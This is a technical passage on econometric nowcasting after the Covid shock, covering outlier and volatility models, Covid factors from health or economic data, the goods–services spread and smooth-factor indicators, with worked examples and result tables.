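When the New York Fed resumed its suspended nowcast in 2023, it adopted several of these features. In the new model, a factor depends on four months of its own past and that of the other factors, plus a shock

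σₜ × sₜ × εₜ

σₜ is a slowly changing volatility, and sₜ is an outlier state that equals one in ordinary months and lies between 2 and 5 in exceptional ones. The idiosyncratic components have shocks of the same form. If large errors keep appearing in one series, the volatility of that series rises; if they appear across related series, the volatility of the factor they share rises.

The New York Fed announced that the new features "significantly improve the forecasting performance of the model", but the documentation by Almuzara and colleagues shows only a small gain for the years in which a comparison is possible. For forecasts made the day before the first official GDP estimate, the mean squared error from 2006 to 2019 was 1.3 for the new model and 1.5 for the old one. For forecasts made a month earlier, the old model did slightly better, at 1.4 against 1.5.

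From late 2020 to early 2023, the new model's mean squared error just before the official estimate was 7.7, or a typical error of 2.8 percentage points. The documentation gives no figure for the old model over that period, so the tests don't show how much the rebuilding improved the nowcast after the pandemic.

In the reconstruction of 2020 by Almuzara and colleagues, the final nowcasts got the direction and rough size of the swings in GDP right, but the intervals were far too narrow:

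| Quarter | Final nowcast | Width of the 68% interval | First official estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, second | −36.6% | 2.8 points | −32.9% |
| 2020, third | 24.9% | 2.7 points | 33.1% |

Allowing for outliers and changing volatility does not guarantee that the intervals will be wide enough. In the third quarter, the official estimate was 8.2 points from the nowcast, about six times the half-width of the interval. When the second-quarter nowcast briefly fell to −143 percent in May, its interval was at most about 6.5 points wide.

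The outlier states may be part of the reason. Once the model attributes a large error to an outlier, it assigns a high probability to the next shock being of ordinary size. This keeps the spike from inflating the intervals after the crisis, but makes them too narrow while the crisis continues. Lenza and Primiceri's gradual decay avoids this problem. Carriero and colleagues considered letting outliers persist, but thought macroeconomic samples might be too short to distinguish persistent outliers from changes in volatility.

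### Discounting large residuals with the score

The models of Antolin-Diaz and colleagues and the New York Fed contain many unobserved quantities, such as the volatility of each series in each month, and estimating these takes long simulations. Artemova and colleagues compute the likelihood without simulation because the factor and the volatility in their model follow directly from the data. Their method relies on the score, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the factor, which indicates which way and how far to move the factor to fit a month's data better.

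In a simple version with one factor and N series, the factor follows

fₜ₊₁ = B fₜ + A gₜ/Wₜ + C gₜ₊₁

where gₜ is a weighted average of the residuals in month t. The divisor Wₜ grows with the size of the residuals:

Wₜ = ν/(N + ν + 2) × (1 + Dₜ/ν)

Dₜ is the sum of the squared residuals, with each residual divided by its usual standard deviation before squaring, and ν is again the degrees of freedom. As ν rises, the distribution approaches the normal and Wₜ approaches one, so the discounting disappears.

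With four series and an invented value of ν = 5, Dₜ is 4 and Wₜ is 0.82 if every residual is one standard deviation. If every residual is ten standard deviations, Dₜ is 400 and Wₜ is 37. The average residual is then ten times as large, but after division by Wₜ it changes next month's factor by only about a fifth as much. The term with C is not divided by Wₜ, so the factor for April 2020 still reflects the collapse.

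Heavy tails also limit how much extreme months affect the parameter estimates. In the example, the extreme month gets about one forty-fifth of the ordinary month's weight in the estimation. Lenza and Primiceri's method would give it one hundredth, so the two approaches have similar effects here. The full model adds a volatility shared by all the series, which rises after large residuals and then decays.

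Artemova and colleagues fitted several versions to the four monthly series behind the Philadelphia Fed's national index. The standard normal model, estimated with the Kalman filter, had a log-likelihood of −3,416. The versions of the score-driven model did as follows:

| Shocks | Constant volatility | Changing volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −3,397 | −2,459 |
| Heavy-tailed | −1,958 | −1,870 |

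Heavy tails alone raise the log-likelihood by more than changing volatility alone does, and once the tails are heavy, changing volatility adds only about 90 points. A few months could account for most of the gap of about 1,550 points between the standard model and the best one. Four residuals of 20 standard deviations in one month lower the log-likelihood by 800 points under a normal distribution and by about 26 under a t distribution with ν = 5. Two such months would produce the whole gap. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against normal shocks of constant size, but weak evidence about the models' accuracy in ordinary months.

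The effect on persistence matters more in practice. The score-driven model with normal shocks gives a persistence of 0.34 if volatility is constant and 0.9 if it can change, compared with 0.02 for the standard model.

Artemova and colleagues also used their method to continue a national version of the leading index that the Philadelphia Fed abandoned. Their version matches the official index up to February 2020, falls steeply during 2020 and shows positive growth after July.

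### What the extra features gain outside a crisis

The US results suggest that outlier terms matter little in normal times. Hong (2026), in *How Should We Model Outliers in Nowcasting?*, tested this on French data with 27 series that start as early as 1980. The comparison covers outliers from a t distribution, rare large outliers like those in the New York Fed's model, and a hybrid with both. The table shows the RMSE of the GDP nowcasts relative to a basic factor model, so that values below one are better:

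| Model | 2005 to the pandemic | Pandemic | After the pandemic, to September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing volatility only | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| With t-distributed outliers | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| With rare large outliers | 0.88 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Hybrid | 0.94 | 0.66 | 1.08 |

Before the pandemic, no outlier model improved on changing volatility alone. During the pandemic, only the hybrid beat the basic model. Afterwards, all four did somewhat worse than the basic model, but the period is short and the differences could be due to chance. Hong calls outlier models "crisis insurance", which is fair if the model allows for the right kind of outlier.

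The hybrid may do better because each simpler version misses some of the outliers in the data. From 1980 to 2019, the average monthly series had about 14 moderate outliers and 0.6 very large ones. The t distribution implied 10.5 moderate outliers and almost no very large ones. The model with rare outliers implied one moderate outlier and 2.8 very large ones. The hybrid came closer overall, with 8.7 moderate outliers and 0.4 very large ones.

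Hong also checked whether adding data from the first wave of the pandemic changed the estimates for earlier years. For GDP, the estimated volatility before the pandemic changed by 9 percent in the hybrid, 47 percent in the model with changing volatility only, and 75 percent in the model with rare large outliers. For industrial production, it changed by 29 to 39 percent in every model. Analysts using these methods should therefore still compare the estimates with and without the pandemic data for each series.

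### When sectors move in unusual proportions

A common scale makes every shock larger by the same factor, so their relative sizes and correlations stay the same. It therefore treats the pandemic as a larger version of an ordinary shock, although services and goods moved in unusual proportions. Lenza and Primiceri call the common scale an approximation and consider it reasonable for a period in which all their variables had record movements.

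Suppose a model has four series with uncorrelated shocks, and in one month three of the residuals are 5 standard deviations and the fourth, for restaurants, is 40. The common scale is then √((3 × 25 + 1,600)/4), or about 20. All four series get about 1/400 of their normal weight, whereas separate scales would give 1/25 to three of them and 1/1,600 to restaurants. Using a common scale hardly affects the coefficients in a sample with hundreds of ordinary months, because one month has little influence with any of these weights.

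The forecast intervals are distorted more. If the unusual proportions last into the next month, the interval is four times too wide for the first three series and only half as wide as it should be for restaurants. A common scale is therefore a reasonable way to protect the parameters, but it describes the uncertainty in each sector poorly.

Separate outlier states let each series have its own scale, but Carriero and colleagues assume that outliers in different series are independent, which is clearly wrong for April 2020. If each of 16 series independently had a 1 percent chance of an outlier in any month, the chance that exactly ten had one in the same month would be about one in 10¹⁶.

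Carriero and colleagues tried replacing the separate states with a common one, but this did not help. They found virtually no outliers before the pandemic, because earlier outliers had usually affected only one or a few series. The common state registered outliers only from March to June 2020.

The 2020 results of Antolin-Diaz and colleagues suggest that the pandemic had both ordinary and unusual effects. Their common factor explained most of the swings in investment-related series, such as capital goods orders and car sales, as in a very deep ordinary recession. The enormous outliers appeared in consumption and labour-market series, which the lockdowns affected directly. The model treats these outliers as unrelated, although they had a common cause.

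As a result, the model cannot use a collapse in restaurants to predict one in hotels or air travel, beyond what both share with the ordinary business cycle. This matters little in a panel of headline series, but in one with many service industries the model leaves out a clear pattern. The Covid factor in the New York Fed's model is meant to capture these shared movements. Almuzara and colleagues fixed its volatility at one and let only the outlier states scale its shocks, because the factor is active for too few months to estimate a changing volatility reliably.

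## Adding a separate factor for the pandemic

To capture what the collapses in restaurants, hotels and air travel had in common, an analyst can keep the ordinary factors and add one that is zero until the pandemic begins:

Xₜ = ΛFₜ + ΓCₜ + eₜ,  with Cₜ = 0 before March 2020

This is the earlier equation with a virus factor, written for all series at once. Cₜ is the Covid factor, Λ holds the loadings on the ordinary factors, and Γ holds the loadings on Cₜ. Ng builds the Covid factor from health statistics, whereas Stock and Watson extract it from economic data alone. Their method goes back to a December 2021 working paper by Danila Maroz, Stock and Watson, *Comovement of Economic Activity During the Covid Recession*. Almuzara and colleagues cite that paper as the most closely related work to the Covid factor in the New York Fed's nowcast.

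### What the restrictions settle

Because C is zero before March 2020, the earlier data depend only on the ordinary factors. The analyst can estimate Λ from those data by principal components, and the pandemic data then have no effect on the estimates for earlier years.

Keeping the loadings Λ constant after that date makes it possible to calculate the ordinary factors separately for each pandemic month, because each month then has dozens of series and only a few unknowns. It also adds fewer parameters. In a panel of 128 series with three factors, a Covid factor adds 128 coefficients, while letting every loading change would add 384.

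The two restrictions do not determine how to divide the collapse between F and C. For any list of numbers a,

ΛFₜ + ΓCₜ = Λ(Fₜ − aCₜ) + (Γ + Λa)Cₜ

so the analyst can shift part of the movement from one to the other without changing the fit. Take two series, goods and services, that both have a loading of 1 on a single ordinary factor. In one month goods are at −5 and services at −35, in pre-pandemic standard deviations. All of these divisions reproduce the data exactly:

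| Division | Ordinary part (goods, services) | Covid part (goods, services) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor explains as much as it can | −20, −20 | +15, −15 |
| Covid affects services only | −5, −5 | 0, −30 |
| Covid explains everything | 0, 0 | −5, −35 |

In the first row, the economy had a very deep ordinary recession and a shift in spending from services to goods. In the last row, it had no ordinary recession. Stock and Watson's method produces the first row and Ng's produces something close to the last, so their "ordinary" factors for 2020 mean different things.

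### Building the factor from health data

Ng extended a panel of 134 monthly US series by ten pandemic months, to December 2020. She measured the virus by the number of new hospitalisations, positive cases or deaths in each month. These numbers trended upward during 2020, so she used their growth:

vₜ = ln(Vₜ/Vₜ₋₁)

| Month | New cases | v (cases) | Deaths | v (deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 16 | – | 5 | – |
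| March 2020 | 196,830 | 9.42 | 4,326 | 6.76 |
| April 2020 | 876,304 | 1.49 | 55,315 | 2.55 |
| May 2020 | 718,191 | −0.20 | 41,137 | −0.30 |
| December 2020 | 6,323,266 | 0.35 | 77,112 | 0.73 |

The March value of v depends heavily on the small case count for February, when tests were scarce. If health authorities had recorded 160 cases in February instead of 16, v would be 7.1 in March instead of 9.4. The February count of hospitalisations was zero, so Ng had to set it to one to calculate a growth rate.

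Ng next removed the effect of the virus from each series. For the ten pandemic months, she regressed the series on a constant and on current and past values of v, then subtracted the fitted values. She subtracted only the series' average from the data before March 2020. She then joined the two parts, standardised them and estimated the factors by principal components.

The hard question was how much of the movement in March and April 2020 to attribute to the virus. Ng tried four answers:

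| Specification | How it removes the virus in March | How it removes the virus in April |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dummy variable | It doesn't; the usual outlier rule replaces extreme values with pre-pandemic averages |
| 2 | A dummy variable | Through March's v |
| 3 | A dummy variable | Through March's and April's v |
| 4 | Through March's v | Through March's and April's v |

The first three specifications attribute everything unusual in March to the virus. The first also treats all of April's movement as economic. The fourth allows for economic shocks in both months and uses the regression to separate them from the effects of the virus.

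In practice, the fourth specification fits March, April and May almost exactly. With two lags, as in the regressors that Ng lists, each of the three virus variables is close to a dummy for a single month. The case-based v is 9.4 in March and never exceeds 1.5 afterwards, so the current value is very large only in March, the first lag only in April and the second lag only in May. Working through the regression shows that the fitted value for each of those months gives that month's own figure a weight of at least 0.97. In Ng's results, the fit for April implies a 13.6 percent fall in payroll employment, which is practically the whole drop.

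For estimating factors and loadings, this method is therefore nearly the same as deleting March to May 2020 and subtracting each series' average over the rest of the year. The health data hardly affect the estimates, which is reassuring because the March value is so fragile. For the same reason, good results from this method are weak evidence that the health data correctly measure the economic effect of the virus.

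### What the correction does to factors, forecasts and responses

The correction preserved the main activity factor. It explained about 16 percent of the variation both before and after Ng extended the sample, and its estimates up to February 2020 were nearly identical, with pairwise correlations above 0.99. The fifth and sixth factors matched their old versions poorly when she used hospitalisations or cases, but their correlations with the old versions were above 0.95 when she used deaths.

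The factor's path during 2020 shows how much the correction removes. Only the first specification has a sharp drop in April, to −3.59 in the version with deaths. In the other three, the activity factor doesn't collapse in the spring, and it ends the year above its February level. This is reasonable for a factor that should reflect only economic shocks, but it makes the factor useless as a measure of how the economy was doing. A nowcast for those months requires adding the effect of the virus back.

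Ng did this in her forecasts by including v as a predictor, in versions based on both cases and deaths. Its lags passed a significance test 30 to 54 percent of the time. She then used the forecast errors to measure economic uncertainty, which is high when many series are hard to predict. The part due to Covid was high in March 2020 and had subsided by the end of the year, while uncertainty about the rest of the economy remained high. She did not test whether adding v made the forecasts more accurate.

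The effect on vector autoregressions (VARs) is easier to judge. In Ng's model of unemployment and industrial production, ten months of unadjusted pandemic data had removed the hump from the responses to an unemployment shock. Adding v and its lags as outside variables, with a shift in the intercept from March 2020, restored it. The fourth specification came closest to the original responses. The estimated shocks also improved:

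| Treatment | Unemployment shock, April 2020 | Production shock, April 2020 | Correlation with pre-Covid unemployment shocks | Correlation with pre-Covid production shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.62 | −11.84 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Specification 1 | 19.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Specification 2 | 0.00 | −0.12 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Specification 3 | −0.04 | −0.14 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Specification 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
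| v as a third variable | 0.09 | −0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Specification 1, which used a dummy for March and a standard outlier rule, made the April unemployment shock twice as large as it was with no treatment. The dummy and the rule were not enough because the largest movements in the labour market came in April.

The last row comes from a VAR that includes v itself, so unemployment and production can affect the spread of the virus. Its responses to an unemployment shock were similar to those from the version that rules this out, and Ng concludes that the data support treating the virus as exogenous, meaning unaffected by the economy. This test has little power, because v differs from zero in only ten months. In the same VAR, the response to a Covid shock is much larger than the response to an economic shock but shorter. Unemployment is back to normal after about a year, and the effect on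 production is statistically significant for only two months.

### Estimating the factor from economic data

Stock and Watson use no health data. They estimate the loadings of three ordinary factors from January 1970 to February 2020, using the 77 of their 128 series that do not overlap through accounting identities (total employment, for example, is the sum of employment in each sector). For each later month they calculate the ordinary factors by regressing that month's data on the old loadings:

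Fₜ = (Λ′Λ)⁻¹Λ′Xₜ

They then subtract ΛFₜ from the data and take the first principal component of what remains. This component is C, and its loadings are Γ.

In the example with goods at −5 and services at −35, both loadings are 1, so the regression sets the ordinary factor, F, to the average, −20. The residuals are +15 for goods and −15 for services, which the Covid factor, C, captures. The squared values of the two series sum to 1,250. The ordinary factor accounts for 800 of this, or 64 percent, and the Covid factor for the other 36 percent. Stock and Watson call this additional share the marginal R² of the Covid factor and calculate it across all series for each month. It exceeded 60 percent from March to July 2020, was below 10 percent from 2022 on, and was essentially zero in 2023.

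The loadings show which series departed most from an ordinary recession. The unit is again one pre-pandemic standard deviation, and C is scaled to equal 1 in April 2020:

| Consumer spending on | Loading on the Covid factor |
|---|---|
| Health care | −60.4 |
| Restaurants and hotels | −40.3 |
| Recreation services | −34.6 |
| Clothing and footwear | −10.7 |
| All goods and services | −3.4 |
| Furniture and household equipment | 12.6 |
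| Recreational goods and vehicles | 16.2 |

A positive loading means that spending in April 2020 fell by less than the ordinary factors predicted, as with goods in the example, not that the pandemic raised spending. In a quarterly version of the model, even GDP has a positive loading, 3.5, because it fell less than it would have in an ordinary recession with factors that low. Employment fell more, so the Covid factor is associated with higher labour productivity.

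The gaps in different sectors largely cancel out in total consumption and total employment, so the old factors did well for both. An analyst whose panel contains only headline series may gain little from adding a Covid factor.

The model fits some series poorly even with the extra factor. Households stocked up on food, alcohol and toilet paper in March 2020, a month before the Covid factor peaked. Air travel recovered strongly in the spring and summer of 2021, later than the model implies. The model also misses the growth in housing starts in the South and West in 2022 and 2023.

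### How strong is the evidence for a single factor?

A single Covid factor can fit any one month perfectly, whatever the pattern across series, because its loadings Γ can equal that month's residuals. A good fit in April 2020 is therefore weak evidence that one factor is enough. Better evidence is that the same loadings also explain most of what the ordinary factors miss in March, May, June and July.

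These months are not independent evidence, though. The series are mostly growth rates, so if restaurants fell furthest in April and then partly recovered, they would also grow fastest in May and June. The same loadings would fit both movements, with the factor changing sign. This supports the view that the pandemic was one large, temporary disturbance, but it gives little basis for estimating how a series would respond to a different epidemic.

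The choice of window also depends on the data. Stock and Watson's factor is small after June 2021 and almost zero after January 2023. The New York Fed's factor runs only from March to September 2020, while the Covid factor in Barigozzi and colleagues' euro-area model lasts until the end of 2021 because lockdowns there continued on and off for longer. End dates like these are easy to choose in hindsight.

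In real time there are even fewer observations. In a reconstruction by Almuzara and colleagues, switching on the Covid factor at the start of April 2020 lowered the nowcast for second-quarter growth from 1.4 percent to -2.2 percent at an annual rate, far short of the actual collapse. The factor could not capture more of the decline because the data on it had not come out yet. A Covid factor is therefore mainly useful for estimating a model after the event.

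### The goods–services spread

Analysts who do not want to estimate a Covid factor can approximate it with two published series. Stock and Watson find that their factor closely follows this spread between the growth rates of real consumer spending on goods and services:

Δln(goods) − 13.5 × Δln(services)

The weight of 13.5 comes from the loadings, which in standard deviations are −30.1 for services and 7.9 for goods, a ratio of 3.8. Growth in goods spending is normally about three and a half times as volatile as growth in services spending, so the weight rises to 13.5 in ordinary growth rates. Gertler (2025), in *Comments on “Recovery from Covid” by James Stock and Mark Watson*, plots the spread with a weight of 3.8, the ratio before this conversion. His version also jumps in 2020, but it gives services much less weight than Stock and Watson's factor does.

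Some invented monthly growth rates show how the spread behaves:

| Month | Goods | Services | Spread, weight 13.5 | Spread, weight 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recession | −2% | −0.1% | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| Both fall equally | −10% | −10% | 125 | 28 |
| Services fall more | −5% | −12% | 157 | 41 |

The spread mostly measures the growth of services spending with the sign reversed, rather than the shift from services to goods. It is large in the second row, even though spending fell at the same rate in both sectors. It works as an indicator of the pandemic because services spending rarely falls much at other times.

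Stock and Watson suggest using the spread in other time-series models as an observable version of the Covid factor. Unlike v, it does not depend on health statistics. The spread moved moderately with the business cycle before 2020, so including its whole history as a control would also remove some ordinary cyclical movement. Setting it to zero before March 2020 avoids this. The spread is also a poor choice of outside variable in a model of consumption, because it consists of consumption data.

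### Why the ordinary factors also collapsed

The ordinary factors can still move sharply when a model includes a Covid factor. In Stock and Watson's model, they fell steeply in the spring of 2020, like the factor of −20 in the example. If an analyst estimates the factors' dynamics from these values, the collapse and rebound distort the estimated persistence just as they would without a Covid factor.

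Stock and Watson distinguish the Covid factor from the Covid shock, the unexpected event that moved it. They assume that the shock can affect the ordinary factors within the same month, while ordinary economic shocks can affect the Covid factor only with a delay. For example, people who spend a stimulus payment in a restaurant may catch the virus there, but a resulting death would typically enter the statistics four to eight weeks later.

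The calculation has three steps. First, they regress C on the previous month's values of C and the ordinary factors:

Cₜ = ρCₜ₋₁ + κ′Fₜ₋₁ + εₜ

They estimate this on the 32 months from July 2020 to February 2023 so that the extreme spring months don't dominate the coefficients. The residual εₜ is the Covid shock, and they use the same coefficients to calculate it for March to June 2020. They then regress each ordinary factor on the current shock and its four previous values. The fitted part is the pandemic's effect on that factor. They subtract this effect to get the part due to ordinary shocks, which they use to study the factors' normal dynamics after March 2020.

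By this calculation, the Covid shock explains 97 percent of the variation in employment growth from March 2020 to December 2021, 95 percent for the unemployment rate, 75 percent for consumption and 37 percent for spending on durable goods. The Covid factor itself adds almost nothing to the fit for total employment, because most of the shock's effect on employment goes through the ordinary factors. The shock raised uncertainty and reduced demand, as shocks in other recessions do.

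Stock and Watson also conclude that the Covid shock caused nearly all of the spring spike in the ordinary factors. Their regression almost had to give this result. The March 2020 shock was much larger than any later one, and because the regression includes the current shock and four lags, it has a separate coefficient for the March shock's effect in each month from March to July. It can therefore attribute almost any movement of the factors in those months to the pandemic. The regression doesn't establish the conclusion, but the conclusion is still very plausible because no other event in March 2020 could have caused such a collapse.

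The lag structure causes the opposite problem later, when pandemic effects that take more than four months to appear count as ordinary shocks. When Stock and Watson presented the paper at a conference, Jón Steinsson asked whether the pattern of the recovery came from unusual ordinary shocks. Watson replied that the early shocks should count as effects of the pandemic and admitted that the model did not capture this explicitly because of its lags.

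The division also depends on what the analyst wants to know. Keeping the collapse in F describes activity in 2020 better, while removing the pandemic's effect improves estimates of normal dynamics. An analyst who needs both can store both versions of the factors, as long as the equation for the factors' dynamics uses the cleaned version or the pre-pandemic coefficients.

### The link to deaths

The best outside evidence for the Covid shock is that it follows the waves of Covid deaths, although Stock and Watson estimated it only from economic data. The relation weakened over time. They regressed the shock on monthly deaths in four successive eight-month periods:

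| Period | Coefficient on deaths |
|---|---|
| March – October 2020 | 0.083 |
| November 2020 – June 2021 | 0.027 |
| July 2021 – February 2022 | 0.025 |
| March – October 2022 | 0.013 |

Stock and Watson don't report standard errors because these estimates, based on eight observations each, are too imprecise. The direction of the change is still easy to explain, since people learned to protect themselves, grew tired of restrictions and eventually had access to a vaccine. Between August 2021 and December 2022, another 475,000 Americans died of Covid, with little effect on the economy.

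Stock and Watson define the shock broadly, to include fear of the virus and the lockdowns as well as illness, so it need not move with deaths. It was largest in March 2020, when Ng's data show 4,326 deaths, and much smaller in December, when they show 77,112. The broad definition makes the shock easier to reconcile with events but harder to test, because a weak response to a wave of deaths can always be interpreted as a smaller shock.

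The weakening relation is a problem for anyone who extends Ng's method beyond 2020. Her coefficients give each series a fixed response to the growth of cases or deaths, so the method would predict economic disruption from later waves that caused little of it. If C is instead estimated from economic data, it becomes smaller in those waves. An analyst who prefers health data would have to let the coefficients change or end the correction once the vaccine was widely available.

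Consistent data on the pandemic are also hard to get. The COVID Tracking Project, which supplied Ng's data, published its last figures on 7 March 2021. Other sources continued, but their hospitalisation figures differ, although Ng found the growth rates quite similar. Case numbers are not comparable over time, because tests were scarce at first and many people later tested at home without reporting the result.

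The assumption that the economy does not affect the virus within a month is fairly safe if people respond to reported deaths, but less so if they respond to infections, which become visible sooner. Stock and Watson argue that infections were a poor guide because testing was delayed and incomplete. They also find that ordinary shocks had only a small net effect on the Covid factor.

### The 2021 stimulus and inflation

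By early 2021 the Covid factor was fading, but the economy was not yet back to normal. Congress approved payments of up to $600 per person in December 2020 and up to $1,400 in March 2021. In Stock and Watson's model, these payments appear as ordinary shocks. The consumption factor's two highest values after the summer of 2020 came in January and March 2021. The March shock was about 2.5 times the January one, close to the ratio of the two payments.

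To estimate the effect of the stimulus, Stock and Watson set the consumption factor's shocks to zero for January to March 2021 and recalculated the recovery. Without the stimulus, consumer spending would have been about 5.3 percent lower at the end of 2022, and unemployment would have reached 5 percent about two months later than it did. In their conference slides, they attribute between a third and a half of the economy's return to its earlier trend to ordinary shocks, which they equate with the stimulus.

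Reichlin accepts their account of the recession and the first rebound, which also fits the nowcast errors she reports. She is less convinced about 2021. From then on, the ordinary factors explain consumption and employment almost perfectly, but they miss two large jumps in government transfers and personal income. She notes that the extra income seems to have gone into savings rather than consumption. The shocks were therefore exceptional in their size and in how they spread across the economy, even though the model classifies them as ordinary. She also doubts that the recalculation shows cause and effect, because it assumes nothing else important happened in those months, although productivity and the labour market were also changing.

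Other conference participants raised related doubts. David Romer pointed out that Congress would almost certainly not have passed any of the packages without the pandemic, so it is odd to treat the later ones as separate shocks that happened to offset the pandemic's damage. Stock replied that a single Covid shock explains the early response, including the first package, but not the later ones. Steven Davis suggested that part of the recovery credited to the stimulus came from people who had left the labour force because of health fears and returned by early 2023. If so, the model misclassifies a slow effect of the pandemic as an ordinary shock.

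If households saved most of the stimulus payments they received in January and March 2021, those months are a poor guide to how consumption normally responds to income. A forecaster mainly needs to know how much they affect the estimates, and can check by adding a dummy for each month to the equation for the factors' dynamics, along with dummies for the later months in which they appear as lags. If the factors' estimated persistence changes much, the Covid factor has not captured everything unusual about the period.

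Gertler also objects that the model leaves out inflation, which he considers as distinctive a feature of the episode as the shift from services to goods. Goods prices led the rise in inflation and increased along with the share of goods in spending, which suggests a connection to the pandemic. But inflation took off only in the late spring of 2021, when the Covid shock was already fading, and Gertler thinks the Covid factor probably explains neither the stimulus nor the supply-chain problems that contributed to it. Reichlin adds that inflation rates differed unusually widely across sectors, and for longer than output growth rates did. She takes this as a sign that changes in relative prices were an important cause of inflation alongside strong demand.

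No study described here tests whether one Covid factor is enough for a panel that includes prices. All of Stock and Watson's series measure real activity. Ng's panel includes prices, but it ends in December 2020, before inflation surged. An analyst with a mixed panel can check whether the residuals of the price series still move together after mid-2021, when C is close to zero. If they do, the model may need a separate factor for inflation, and forcing C to stay active until 2023 would mix two episodes with different causes.

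## Extracting smooth factors from a sample that includes 2020 and the recovery

Some indicators leave out short-lived movements on purpose. A strike or a warm winter can change GDP growth for a quarter without changing the direction of the economy, so the producers of these indicators use smooth factors to estimate only the slow-moving part of growth. The pandemic combined a collapse and rebound lasting a few months with a recovery that took about two years, and a smooth factor reacts very differently to each.

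### Growth without fluctuations of a year or less

The best-known indicator of this kind is €-coin, which the Bank of Italy and the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR) publish every month. CEPR (2023) describes it as an estimate of quarterly euro-area GDP growth without seasonal variations, measurement errors and short-run volatility. Its formal target is GDP growth excluding all fluctuations with a period of one year or less.

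Statisticians define the frequency of a fluctuation as 2π divided by its period. In monthly data, a one-year period has a frequency of 2π/12, or π/6, and the fastest visible fluctuation, with a period of two months, has a frequency of π. An ideal low-pass filter keeps the frequencies below π/6 and removes the rest. It does this with a weighted average of past and future months:

slow part of xₜ = xₜ/6 + Σⱼ [sin(πj/6)/(πj)] (xₜ₋ⱼ + xₜ₊ⱼ),  j = 1, 2, …

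The weight is 0.167 on the month itself, 0.159 on each neighbouring month, 0.106 three months away and zero six months away. Further out, the weights alternate in sign and fade slowly. Analysts usually cut the filter off at a fixed distance on each side, for example 36 months, as Marianne Baxter and Robert King proposed in 1999.

At the end of the sample, where a nowcaster needs it, the filter breaks down because half of its weights belong to months that haven't happened yet. The analyst can fill them with average growth or with forecasts. Suppose a series in an invented example falls to −19 standard deviations in one month, rebounds to +15 in the next and then returns to its average. The estimate for the month of the collapse depends heavily on what stands in for the future:

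| Values used for the following months | Slow part in the month of the collapse |
|---|---|
| Average growth | −3.2 |
| Forecasts with persistence 0.9 | −9.9 |
| The actual later data | −0.8 |

Forecasts do worst here because they project the collapse forward. In calmer times they usually improve on the average.

### Averaging across series instead of months

New Eurocoin, the version of €-coin that Filippo Altissimo and four co-authors published in 2010, avoids the problem by averaging across series within one month. Suppose a slow movement S affects spending on goods and services equally, while a short-lived movement H shifts spending from services to goods:

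goods = S + H
services = S − 0.5H

An average with a weight of one third on goods and two thirds on services equals S exactly, because H cancels out. It uses only the current month's figures, so the estimate for the latest month is as good as the estimate for any other.

This works only if the series respond to slow and fast movements in different proportions. If H raised goods and services equally, no set of weights could separate it from S. With two series and some noise, the separation is never perfect, but a panel of a hundred series offers many more combinations.

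### How to find the weights

Giovannelli, Lippi and Proietti (2023), in *Band-Pass Filtering with High-Dimensional Time Series*, refined this method and applied it to the United States. Marco Lippi had also worked on New Eurocoin. Their algorithm starts from the spectral density matrix, which shows how much of the variance of each series, and of the covariance of each pair, comes from each frequency. They estimate it as

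Σ(θ) = (1/2π) Σₖ (1 − |k|/21) Γₖ e^(−iθk),  k = −20, …, 20

Here θ is the frequency, and Γₖ holds the covariances between the standardised series in one month and the same series k months earlier. The term in brackets reduces the weight on long lags. They calculate the matrix at 151 frequencies between −π and π.

At each frequency they keep only the few largest eigenvalues and the matching eigenvectors. This principal components analysis separates the common part of the data from the idiosyncratic part. They then integrate over the slow band by adding up the common parts at the 25 frequencies between −π/6 and π/6. With the right scaling, the result is the covariance matrix of the slow common movements, written Γ_slow below.

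Now they look for the weights z that give the smoothest average. If Γ is the ordinary covariance matrix of the series, the share of the average's variance that is both slow and common is

μ = z′Γ_slow z / z′Γz

The weights with the highest share solve the generalised eigenvalue problem

Γ_slow z = μΓz

This has several solutions. The one with the largest μ gives the first smooth factor, the next largest gives the second, and so on. Each factor's value in month t is z′Xₜ, a weighted average of that month's data.

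The last step regresses quarterly GDP growth on the factors. As in an ordinary nowcasting model, quarterly growth is a weighted sum of five months' growth, with weights 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, so the same weights are applied to the monthly factors. The regression uses only the low frequencies of GDP growth and the factors, which keeps erratic quarters of GDP from affecting the coefficients. The fitted equation gives a monthly estimate of the slow-moving component of GDP growth.

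### The test on American data

Giovannelli and colleagues tested their indicator, US COIN, on 122 monthly series from FRED-MD, a public database. For each month from January 1980 to December 2018, they re-estimated everything on a rolling sample of about twenty years. The true slow part of growth is unobservable, so they compared each estimate with the value from the two-sided filter, which also uses three years of later data.

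Three rival methods faced the same test. One put ordinary principal components through the same regression. The others applied the two-sided filter to GDP growth itself, after extending the series with either its average or forecasts from a simple autoregression. The table gives mean squared errors and revisions as fractions of the target's variance:

| Method | Error, quarterly growth | Error, annual growth | Revision after one month, quarterly growth |
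|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth factors (US COIN) | 0.333 | 0.291 | 0.185 |
| Ordinary principal components | 0.378 | 0.315 | 0.354 |
| Filter with forecasts | 0.406 | 0.301 | 0.203 |
| Filter with average growth | 0.479 | 0.509 | 0.168 |

For quarterly growth, the smooth factors reduced the mean squared error by 12 percent compared with ordinary principal components, or the root mean squared error by about 6 percent. The difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. A better argument for smooth factors is that their revisions were only about half as large. For annual growth, the smooth factors were barely more accurate than the filter with simple forecasts.

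The test used the January 2022 vintage of the data for every date, so it leaves out the revisions a nowcaster would have faced at the time.

Giovannelli and colleagues ended their sample in December 2019, although the January 2022 vintage covered the pandemic. They describe the pandemic as a major structural break, mention Ng's correction as a possible solution, and leave estimating smooth factors on an extended sample to future research.

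### What the collapse and the recovery add to the slow band

A single extreme month has equal power at every frequency. The slow band covers one sixth of the frequencies, so it contains one sixth of the month's sum of squares, or about 60 out of 361 for a month at −19. The ideal filter turns the −19 into −19/6, or about −3.2, and gives the surrounding months negative values too.

A quick rebound cancels most of this. If +15 follows a month later, the slow part in the month of the collapse is only about −0.8, and the slow band receives about 7 out of a total of 586. A very slow fluctuation hardly changes from one month to the next, so what matters for it is the sum of the two values, which is −4. A longer and much milder movement adds far more:

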